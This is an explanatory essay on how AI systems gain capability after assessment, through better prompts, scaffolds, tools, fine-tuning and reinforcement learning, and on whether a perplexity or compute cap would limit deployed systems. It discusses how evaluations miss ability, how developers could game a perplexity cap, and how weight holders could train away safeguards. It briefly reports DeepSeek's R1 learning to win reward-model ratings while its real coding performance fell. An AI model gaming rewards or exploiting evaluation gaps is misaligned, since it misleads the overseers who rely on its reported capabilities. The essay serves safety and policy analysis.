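# Capability gains after an AI model has been assessed: how large they are, and whether a cap on the model limits the deployed system

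## What an assessment covers and what can change afterwards

Companies usually test what an AI model can do before releasing it, and sometimes an outside evaluator tests it too. The test happens at one moment and in one setup. Afterwards, people find better instructions for the same model, connect it to other software, let it work longer on each problem or train it further, and the resulting system can do more than the test recorded. Anyone who relies on the test, whether to approve a release or to write a law, needs to know how large these capability gains can be.

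The difference can be large even on a single day. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which tested it on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The same model's best score was 62.7% when the software around it carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% when that software used OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's earlier reasoning. It is unclear which figure belongs in a record of what GPT-6 Astra can do, or whether a third setup would have produced a different one.

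### From a training run to a working system

GPT-6 Astra and its rivals are language models. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, the weights, from which a computer calculates what text is likely to come next. It reads and writes in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first large training run, the developer runs an enormous body of general text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually follows. The standard measure of success is the loss, the model's average surprise per token:

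$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, which is easier to read than $L$, and lower values of both are better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

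After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers therefore fine-tune it, in the broad sense of training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. Much of this work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training process strengthens whatever led to a good result. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

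The weights do nothing until a program, called the scaffold or harness, runs them. In a system that acts on its own, the scaffold works as a loop. It sends the model a prompt with the task and whatever history it has kept. The model replies with text, which may include a command such as "search for this" or "run this code". The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the history and calls the model again, until the task is done or the budget runs out. The model retains nothing between calls except what the scaffold passes back, which is why two harnesses can produce such different scores from the same weights. Each pass through the loop also uses computation, called inference-time compute, which testers often count in tokens.

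Testers measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each score applies only to the combination of weights, prompt, tools, scaffold and compute budget tested, even when the headline mentions only the model.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, named later improvements to a model "post-training enhancements" and sorted them into five types: tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The types overlap, and they do not divide neatly into those that change the model's weights and those that don't. A web browser is a tool outside the model, but one of the systems in their survey needed fine-tuning before it could use one.

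The pretrained model, the certified model and the deployed system are easy to confuse. The pretrained model is the result of the first training run. The certified model is the exact set of weights that somebody assessed and found to be below a stated capability level. The deployed system is what people use, and it includes a model, its prompts, tools, scaffold and compute budget, and any other models it calls. If a customer builds a new scaffold, the deployed system changes but the certified model inside it does not. If a customer fine-tunes the certified model, its weights are no longer the ones that were assessed, although the product may keep the same name.

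### What laboratories and governments assess today

Most tests for dangerous capabilities are run on the model after its further training, inside a scaffold the tester chooses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and requires a safety review before moving to the next. These evaluations cover part of the deployed system, but they cannot cover scaffolds that customers write after the review.

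Government institutes face the same difficulty. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute as tracking results across models and test setups over time, and treating any one benchmark result as a snapshot. Developers also measure the pretrained model, using its loss. Kaplan says this loss helps them forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and that laboratories rarely share the figures.

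An assessor needs a capability threshold before certifying a model. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that can interactively advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A model with that ability would trigger strict conditions on its deployment and storage. By certifying a model, the assessor would be stating that it lacks this ability.

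A certificate in the strict sense would also need an agreed way of measuring and an independent body to sign the result, and little of that seems to exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a regulatory framework that OpenAI had proposed to policymakers. It found the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions much less developed than the rest, and judged that most of the framework's working parts had yet to be built. In practice, the developer makes the finding. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs at each threshold, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside evaluators contribute, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) called external reviews "far from independent". Certification in the loose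 sense that currently applies is a developer's or evaluator's finding that a model lies below a threshold.

### The proposal to cap capability, and the objection

Some people want to use findings of this kind to set a limit on AI capability. The limit would hold capability at the level that present assurance methods can cover, and would rise only when those methods improve. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and use the comparison in shared safety standards. Developers would accept common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in Mint, *What is perplexity metric*).

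Older versions limit computation. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a global cap on compute and an international institution. Companies developing powerful systems would have to give the institution affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction stayed acceptably low. The essay *Keep the Future Human* has an international agency set a computation limit, which it could raise given something like provable safety guarantees or lower as algorithms improve. The power to lower the limit matters because a better training method produces a stronger model on the same hardware. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentator from the evaluation organisation METR cites as an advantage of perplexity that it reflects such progress, unlike a count of computation.

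It is unclear how high such a cap would be, because current assurance methods are immature. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is working towards that standard.

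The objection is that a limit on the model may not limit the system. Pachocki himself concedes part of this in the passage that Mint reproduces, where he lists the weaknesses of perplexity. One is that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, greatly increases what the model can do without reducing its perplexity. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning either. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and keep releasing more capable systems.

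Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version of the cap, under which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development. One of their worries is that developers could game the measure. They point out that an extremely capable model could surely do without the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it is.

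Limiting tested capability instead of perplexity helps with some of this, but a similar problem remains. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* floats a cap on the capability of the models companies may use to automate AI research. Its best guess at a workable rule is that companies may use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This sets a minimum age for the weights, but unless the rule also covers the scaffold, engineers would have those months to improve everything around the weights.

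Pachocki would answer the general objection by saying that the surprises come from pretraining. In his account, the other methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced, so a limit on pretraining would limit the source of that intelligence. If he is right, the pretrained model sets some kind of ceiling on ability, and the dispute is about how far below it today's assessed systems are. If later training and longer computation can instead keep adding ability, there may be no ceiling low enough to be useful.

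### Ability that was missed and ability that is new

A system can outperform its assessment for two different reasons. One is that the model could already do the task, but the tester failed to elicit the ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a clear example from one game. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved anything beyond the game's first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels under a different harness. The improvement came from the harness settings, with no retraining.

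Elicitation is a tester's effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, and it falls short often enough that evaluators have named the problem. Gringras and Salahshoor credit Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, with the term "evals gap" for cases where a model fails when simply asked but succeeds with tools and a better setup. They also cite METR's finding that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks that require a model to act over many steps.

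Small shortfalls in a test's setup also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example with nine aspects of a test, such as tools, scaffold and reasoning settings. If each reaches 95% of the best available performance and the effects multiply, the test shows $0.95^9$, or about 63%, of what the system could do. At 90% each, it shows 39%. They note that real settings interact and can make up for one another, so the example illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate its size.

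Readers can rarely check for such shortfalls. In the pair's audit of academic research, only 21.2% of the papers on reasoning models stated in the full text whether the tester had switched reasoning on. Developers' own safety assessments may document more, but readers can't check any capability finding for a shortfall if its setup isn't reported.

The other reason is that somebody has added ability since the assessment. Fine-tuning on a specialist data set can teach a model things that no prompt would have drawn out of it before. A tool can also add ability to the system without changing the model. Davidson and colleagues give the example of connecting a model to robotic hardware that synthesises chemicals. Testing the weights alone could not have shown that the system could make chemicals.

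In practice, it is hard to tell whether training after pretraining reveals a skill or creates it, and the two chief scientists describe this training differently. Pachocki writes of harnessing what pretraining produced, while Kaplan writes of a reinforcement learning stage that teaches. If a model solves one problem in a hundred before fine-tuning and ninety after, either description seems fair.

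An assessor who misses an ability the model already has makes a mistake, because better elicitation could have found it. No assessor can find an ability that does not exist yet, so the only options are to allow a safety margin for it or test again later.

Someone who relies on the certificate has much less reason to care whether the original test was careless or merely out of date. Suppose a regulator allowed a model's release because the assessment found it could not help a novice build a weapon, and a year later a system running on that model can. The regulator's decision rested on a claim about the danger people would face, and that claim is now false. Knowing what went wrong may help prevent the next case, but it does not make this system less dangerous.

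### Who can make which change

What happens to a model after assessment depends a good deal on who has access to it, and to which part.

| Who | Changes around the weights | Changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Better prompts, worked examples, and whatever tools and reasoning settings the product offers | None |
| Customer with a fine-tuning service | Own scaffold and tools, repeated attempts, combinations with other models | Further training on the customer's own data, within the provider's rules |
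| Holder of the weights | All of these, without the provider's monitoring or usage limits | Any further training the holder can pay for, including training that removes safeguards |
| Developer | All of these, plus internal tools and far more computation | Any further training, including large reinforcement learning runs, or a new pretrained model |

A customer who has only programming access, with no fine-tuning service, can still do everything in the middle column of the second row. That covers most of what people mean by building an AI agent.

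Few organisations could pretrain a frontier model in 2023, but a much wider range of people could improve one, in ways its developer might not have anticipated, because improvements cost far less. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In the enhancements they surveyed, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training run and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a $50 million model, that is less than $500,000 and $5,000 respectively, excluding the engineers' time. Some enhancements also made each answer far more expensive to compute. With one method, which rates a hundred candidate solutions and submits the best, an answer cost about 200 times as much, but for a single user that is still tiny compared with the cost of pretraining.

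## Expressing a gain as extra training compute

The changes people make after an assessment are hard to compare because their gains are measured on different benchmarks. It isn't obvious whether ten more percentage points on competition mathematics is a bigger improvement than ten more on a multiple-choice knowledge test, or how either compares with a 10% fall in perplexity. In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a reasonable yardstick because models generally do better on most tasks when trained with more of it.

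If a rule caps training compute and somebody finds an enhancement with a gain of 10, a model trained right up to the cap would, with the enhancement, perform on the benchmark in question like an unenhanced model trained with ten times the permitted compute. How much this should worry a regulator depends on how reliable the figure of 10 is.

### How the calculation works

The definition has four steps:

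1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute $C$, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model would need to reach $p^*$ without the enhancement.
4. Divide to get the gain, $C'/C$.

A gain of 1 means the enhancement made no difference. The definition assumes that every model involved is compute-optimal, meaning that nobody could have reached the same performance with less compute. Developers can use training compute for a larger model or for more text, and a poor balance between the two wastes some of it.

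The third step is the hard one because it usually concerns a model that nobody has trained. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they worked out $C'$ from other people's published results.

Davidson and colleagues sometimes found a larger plain model that the enhanced model beat, which gave them a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. It outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations for Toolformer and $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ for GPT-3, which is about 20 times as many. The gain was therefore equivalent to more than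 20 times the training compute, assuming that a scaled-up Toolformer without its tools would have performed like GPT-3, although the two come from different model families. The gain depended heavily on the task. The bound was only 7 for question answering, and Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it had a translator.

Where no such pair existed, they sometimes used a curve. Their example is a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to mathematics problems so that the system can submit the best one. The usual way to train a verifier is to check whether each solution's final answer is right, which also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. With process supervision, people instead mark every step of the reasoning, and the verifier learns to predict their marks. This raised the system's score by about 8 percentage points.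 The same research included a model pretrained with roughly 200 times as much compute, which scored 72% with the usual kind of verifier, against 52% for the smaller model. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then a 200-fold increase buys 20 points, and 8 points are worth

$$\frac{C'}{C} = 200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

The gain is therefore about 8. Training the verifier this way took about 0.001% of the pretraining compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps. At five seconds a step, that is more than 1,100 hours of work, which a measure of compute does not include.

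### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues estimated gains for a range of techniques across their five types, generally using one research paper for each technique. When a paper allowed several comparisons on the same benchmark, they used the highest gain unless they had a specific reason to reject it. This gives the tightest lower bound if the gain is the same for models of every size. Otherwise, it favours the size at which the technique works best.

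| Enhancement | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about time; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, which uses a web browser | Tools | About 13 on long-form questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | Tools | 43 on one text-prediction data set; almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 times |
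| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompts | Over 26 on one set of language tasks; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Prompts | About 9 on several benchmarks; less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions | Scaffolds | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Choosing solutions | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
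| Process supervision of a verifier | Choosing solutions | About 8 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Minerva, fine-tuned on cleaned scientific papers | Data | About 5 on two easier benchmarks; over 67 on two harder ones | About 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned to follow instructions | Data | Over 3,900 on human ratings; over 130 on three benchmarks; little or none on many others | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

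Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the gains were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and many to more than 20 times. In a shorter summary, they gave a typical range of 5 to 30 times "for relevant benchmarks".

The one-time cost was usually under 1%, but Minerva's was higher. Each answer cost anywhere from the same as before to well over 100 times as much. The cost per answer matters most to a company with millions of customers, because it can spread a one-time cost over all of them but has to pay the higher cost for every answer.

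Some later fine-tuning has cost much more. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes out long chains of reasoning before answering. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports an estimate that teaching it to do this with reinforcement learning took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations and cost around $1 million, about 20% of the cost of pretraining the underlying model. Many organisations could still afford this, but it is a much larger share of the budget than in the 2023 survey.

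Multiplying a current model's assessed level by the figures in the table would be a mistake. Most of the figures compare an enhanced model with a plain one from 2020 to 2022, and developers now build several of the same techniques into their models before assessment. For example, fine-tuning of the kind that produced InstructGPT was already standard practice by the time of the survey. Its gains are therefore part of the certified model, and only improvements beyond it would count as gains after assessment. The table is better evidence of how much one period of research could add to unaided models.

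### Why some of the gains are implausible

The largest figure in the table, 3,900 for InstructGPT, is one of the least informative. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, and then by reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of its answers. Fine-tuning raised those ratings more than making the model 30 times larger did, and reinforcement learning raised them more than making it a further 130 times larger did. The 3,900 comes from multiplying the two. But the reinforcement learning was meant to improve those ratings, and Davidson and colleagues call the measure overly optimistic for that reason. On three benchmarks of truthfulness and summarising, InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion, a gain of more than 130, but on many other benchmarks there was little or no gain.

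Estimates from a fitted curve can be unreliable, as Minerva's results show. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM model, fine-tuned on scientific papers with the mathematical notation left intact. On the MATH benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Since the larger PaLM took about 67 times as much compute to train, the gain was over 67. Davidson and colleagues also fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of compute and extended it to Minerva's score, which gave a gain of 1,700. When Minerva also generated many solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer, the estimate rose to 1,200,000. On two easier benchmarks, the same method gave gains of 6 and 12.

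They describe some of these estimates as implausibly high, and the process-supervision formula shows how such numbers arise. The points added by extra compute are the denominator of the exponent, so the less extra compute helps, the larger the estimated gain, even if the enhancement's effect is unchanged. If 200 times the compute had added 5 points instead of 20, the same 8-point improvement would have had a gain of $200^{8/5}$, or about 4,800. If the extra compute had added only 2 points, the gain would have been 1.6 billion.

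The straight line is a simplification, because benchmark scores often follow something closer to an S-shaped curve, staying low at first, then climbing, then levelling off near the maximum. A line fitted to the low part will badly underestimate what more compute would achieve once the curve begins to climb, so it will overestimate how much extra compute would match the gain. A very large gain may also imply a model that is impossible to train, because, as Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes, the pretraining run might need more text than exists.

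Even the lower bounds can be too high if the larger model in the comparison isn't compute-optimal. The estimate of 9 for chain of thought came from PaLM models that had all trained on the same amount of text. That was too little for the largest model, which was therefore weaker than its training compute suggests and easier to beat. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models that they expected to have a better balance between size and training text. On seven of eight benchmarks, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since the second set of tasks included less mathematics. Still, anyone who quotes the survey's estimate of 9 should probably quote the lower figures too.

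Published gains are also biased upward, because researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does well and are more likely to include a comparison with a larger model when it makes the method look good. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to correct for this by estimating the gain on an average task. They used a crude rule, dividing the important tasks into five families and giving an enhancement that helped with only one family a fifth of its measured gain. This reduced WebGPT's gain to 8, chain of thought's to 3 and InstructGPT's to 30. They are open about how much of this is guesswork, but adjusting the gains downward seems right.

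For some systems, a gain can't be expressed as extra training compute. A language model alone can't operate the survey's chemistry robots, however much compute went into training it. Lifland and colleagues make the same point about internet access, arguing that a hypothetical GPT-6 without it would probably do worse than GPT-4 with it on any task that requires acting online. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing agents with each other instead, but there was little data for this in 2023. The survey therefore has few estimates for scaffolds, which are among the easiest things for a customer to add after a model's release.

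### What a twenty-fold gain means

Ability rises slowly with compute, which is one reason a gain of 20 on one benchmark does not make a model 20 times better. In the process-supervision example, a gain of 8 corresponded to 8 percentage points. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a rough guess that ten times the effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, raises skill by about one standard deviation. On that guess, a gain of 20 is worth about 1.3 standard deviations, which would move an average performer to around the 90th percentile if skill follows a bell curve. The uncertainty is large, and other methods in the same post give estimates several times as high.

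The other reason is that more pretraining improves a model at most things, while many enhancements improve it at only a few. Toolformer's calculator, for example, helps with little besides arithmetic. This difference may explain an apparent disagreement. In their survey, Davidson and colleagues conclude that enhancements can cheaply deliver improvements that would otherwise take ten or a hundred times as much pretraining. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites that survey for the view that enhancements are unlikely to make a model as capable as those pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. The survey's evidence supports the first claim on particular benchmarks, but it gives much less reason to expect a small enhanced model to match a large one overall.

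However, a narrow gain may be enough for a dangerous task. An enhancement that made a model better at helping to design a weapon would be worrying even if it left the model's translation ability unchanged.

### Estimates since 2023

Davidson and colleagues wanted controlled experiments, with compute-optimal models from a single family and benchmarks chosen in advance. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to this for retrieval in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. In retrieval, a program searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. They trained five models by the same recipe and let each one search the data sets its training text came from. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the models' scores without retrieval on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and used the curve to find the gain from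 retrieval.

| Model size (parameters) | Plain score | Score with retrieval | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

The average gain was just under 5. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions made little difference, so the models weren't simply looking up the answers. The gain averaged about 6 in science and mathematics and 2.5 in the humanities.

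The decline with size matters when applying these figures to a frontier model. After an initial rise, each larger model gained less from retrieval, and the largest was trained with only about a twenty-seventh of the compute that Davidson and colleagues give as an estimate for GPT-4. The gain might keep shrinking in larger models, but the experiment doesn't show how far. Other enhancements help larger models more, as chain of thought usually does.

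If the gain changes with size, its definition also matters. Davidson and colleagues ask how much more compute a plain model would need to match an enhanced one. One could also ask how much less compute an enhanced model would need to match a plain one, but the two answers agree only if the gain is constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies improvements to pretraining, uses the saving in compute and treats the gain as a function $f(C)$ of the compute at which it is measured. Gains from reinforcement learning seem to need similar treatment. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that lower pretraining loss predicts better results from the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that more pretraining data makes results improve faster as reinforcement learning increases.

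Matching a larger model's benchmark score does not mean that an enhanced model can do the same things. In the table, the smallest model with retrieval scored almost the same as the next size up without it. But adding retrieval changed 28.1% of the small model's answers, while moving to the larger model changed 39.7%.

Fang and colleagues combined retrieval with repeated attempts and a majority vote on Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Meta had already released. Its MMLU score rose from 71.6% to 82.1% with no change to the weights, which they estimated was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of at least 11.

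The most important later estimate concerns reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models and used it to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

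That is close to the typical gain in the 2023 survey, but it seems to apply much more widely. Only about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. The improvement was largest in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers during training, and very small on a test of creative writing. Epoch AI warns that most benchmarks consist of questions with checkable answers, so the average may be less informative about ordinary work.

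The estimate is quite uncertain. OpenAI has not said which ordinary model each reasoning model started from, so the pairs are partly guesses. Companies also rarely publish the information needed for such calculations. Epoch AI, for example, left out Google's Gemini models because it had no compute estimates for them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which applies the unit to improvements in training methods, notes that its estimates cannot account for differences in training data.

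A reasoning model's gain also combines the effect of its training with the effect of letting it write more. Epoch AI tried to separate the two using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. Epoch assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and found that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. Ord objects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that even without extended reasoning, the newer model's answers were about twice as long as the older model's. When he compared the two models at equal length, longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the percentage-point improvement on GPQA Diamond, 82% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 92% on a harder set.

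Ord's method seems better for separating the two, although it relies on a single pair of models and on the assumption about how they are related. If he is right, most of the gain has to be paid for again with every answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) accepts that harder tasks need more computation, but argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. A gain that only a well-funded user can afford at first may therefore become cheap while the certified model is still in use.

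Lifland and colleagues also tried to estimate how fast the total gain from all enhancements was growing. Their central estimate was a factor of ten a year, with a range of 4 to 40 depending on how well they assumed enhancements combine, and they ask readers not to take the number too seriously. By the end of the project, they had concluded that the unit has "serious flaws", especially over longer periods. They recommend that future work mostly track raw performance on benchmarks that relate directly to dangerous capabilities.

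This is probably good advice for assessors. They cannot tell whether a gain equivalent to 10 times the training compute has taken a system past a capability threshold unless they also know how performance on the dangerous task itself improves with compute.

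## Further training of the certified weights

The most direct way to raise a certified model's performance is to keep training it. The gain depends partly on the training method and partly on how thoroughly the developer had trained the model before the assessment, because a half-trained model will score low at first and then improve a lot with further training.

### How further training changes a model

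In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects prompts and pairs each one with a good response. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of each response more likely, using the same calculation as in pretraining but on much less text, chosen more carefully. After enough examples, the model answers new prompts in a similar way.

The hard part is usually getting good examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1. The main supervised stage used about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. That is 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used in pretraining. Guo, Yang and colleagues also see a drawback in copying human solutions, which often leave out the moments when a person checks a step or abandons a wrong approach. A model trained on such solutions may not learn to do either.

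Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs no worked solutions. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known numerical answer or a coding problem with a set of test cases. DeepSeek's version works like this:

1. The model makes 16 separate attempts at a question.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, $r_i$, of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A smaller matter, whether the answer has the required format, also counts towards the reward.)
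3. The program compares each attempt with the rest of its group, which gives the attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

4. The training process adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in the others less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment, so that one lucky batch cannot pull the model far off course.

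Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Counting correctness alone, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question about how to get it right. The method therefore depends on the model sometimes succeeding. This fits the view in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that this training mostly strengthens behaviour already latent in the pretrained model.

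Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the model has to write out every attempt. DeepSeek's first run had 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts, and some of them could be up to 65,536 tokens long.

Training a model with rewards requires a reliable way to check its answers. When Guo and colleagues rewarded R1 using another model's ratings of how helpful its answers were, R1 learned to get high ratings, and the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. They therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final run. This means that some dangerous skills are easier to train than others. A program can check whether an attack on a practice server succeeded, but it can't easily check whether a laboratory procedure would work.

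The remaining method is distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. The stronger model answers a large set of prompts, and the trainer discards the bad answers and uses the rest for supervised fine-tuning of the weaker model. Developers use distillation to make small models that cost little to run. For example, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta distilled the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer from its larger Muse model.

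| Method | Data | Computation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with good responses | Usually small; for R1, under 0.1% as much text as pretraining, even after three passes | The weights, or a hosted service |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Questions and a program that checks the answers | Larger; 101,000 chip-hours for DeepSeek's first run | The weights, or a service that offers this kind of training |
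| Distillation | A stronger model's responses | As for supervised fine-tuning, plus the cost of generating the responses | The weaker model's weights or a hosted service, and the stronger model's outputs |

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment on how much later improvement an assessor should allow for. It ran several versions of GPT-4, from before and after OpenAI's further training, in the same simple scaffold. Then it kept the last version fixed and improved the scaffold.

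The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. They included programming puzzles, faulty servers to repair, a small web service to build, a simple machine learning experiment, two very easy hacking exercises, hard science questions and rough numerical estimates. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the total weight. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, which METR meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. The success rate had levelled off by that point. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents.

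| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Basic, with an example of how an agent behaves in the prompt | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | Better prompts, more tools and a trained action-rater | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's training accounts for the rise from 5% to 30%. That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's previous model, with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

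METR's own improvements then raised the rate from 30% to 38%. METR rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files, looking at images and organising the agent's reasoning. It also fine-tuned a copy of the same model on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions. At every step the agent generated eight actions and took the one this copy rated highest. The gain of 8 percentage points was not statistically significant, so a different selection of tasks could have made it disappear. Two publicly available agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, even after METR had adapted them.

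METR gives reasons why these gains may be overestimated. It chose tasks that it expected to be suitably difficult for these agents, and it included some families only after seeing an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo succeed at them. This would exaggerate the differences between agents in that range. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, which could probably have scored above 5% with better prompts.

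Other features of the experiment may have led METR to underestimate the gains. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI had probably trained its model less for and which may therefore have been easier to improve. METR had to fine-tune the model through OpenAI's service, which allowed only supervised training and probably changed only a small part of the model. It also left out some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations of the tasks. Finally, METR worked mainly on its GPT-4 agents and reused the same techniques for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the true gap between the two models may be smaller than the measured one. A smaller gap would make the gain from training larger when expressed in model generations.

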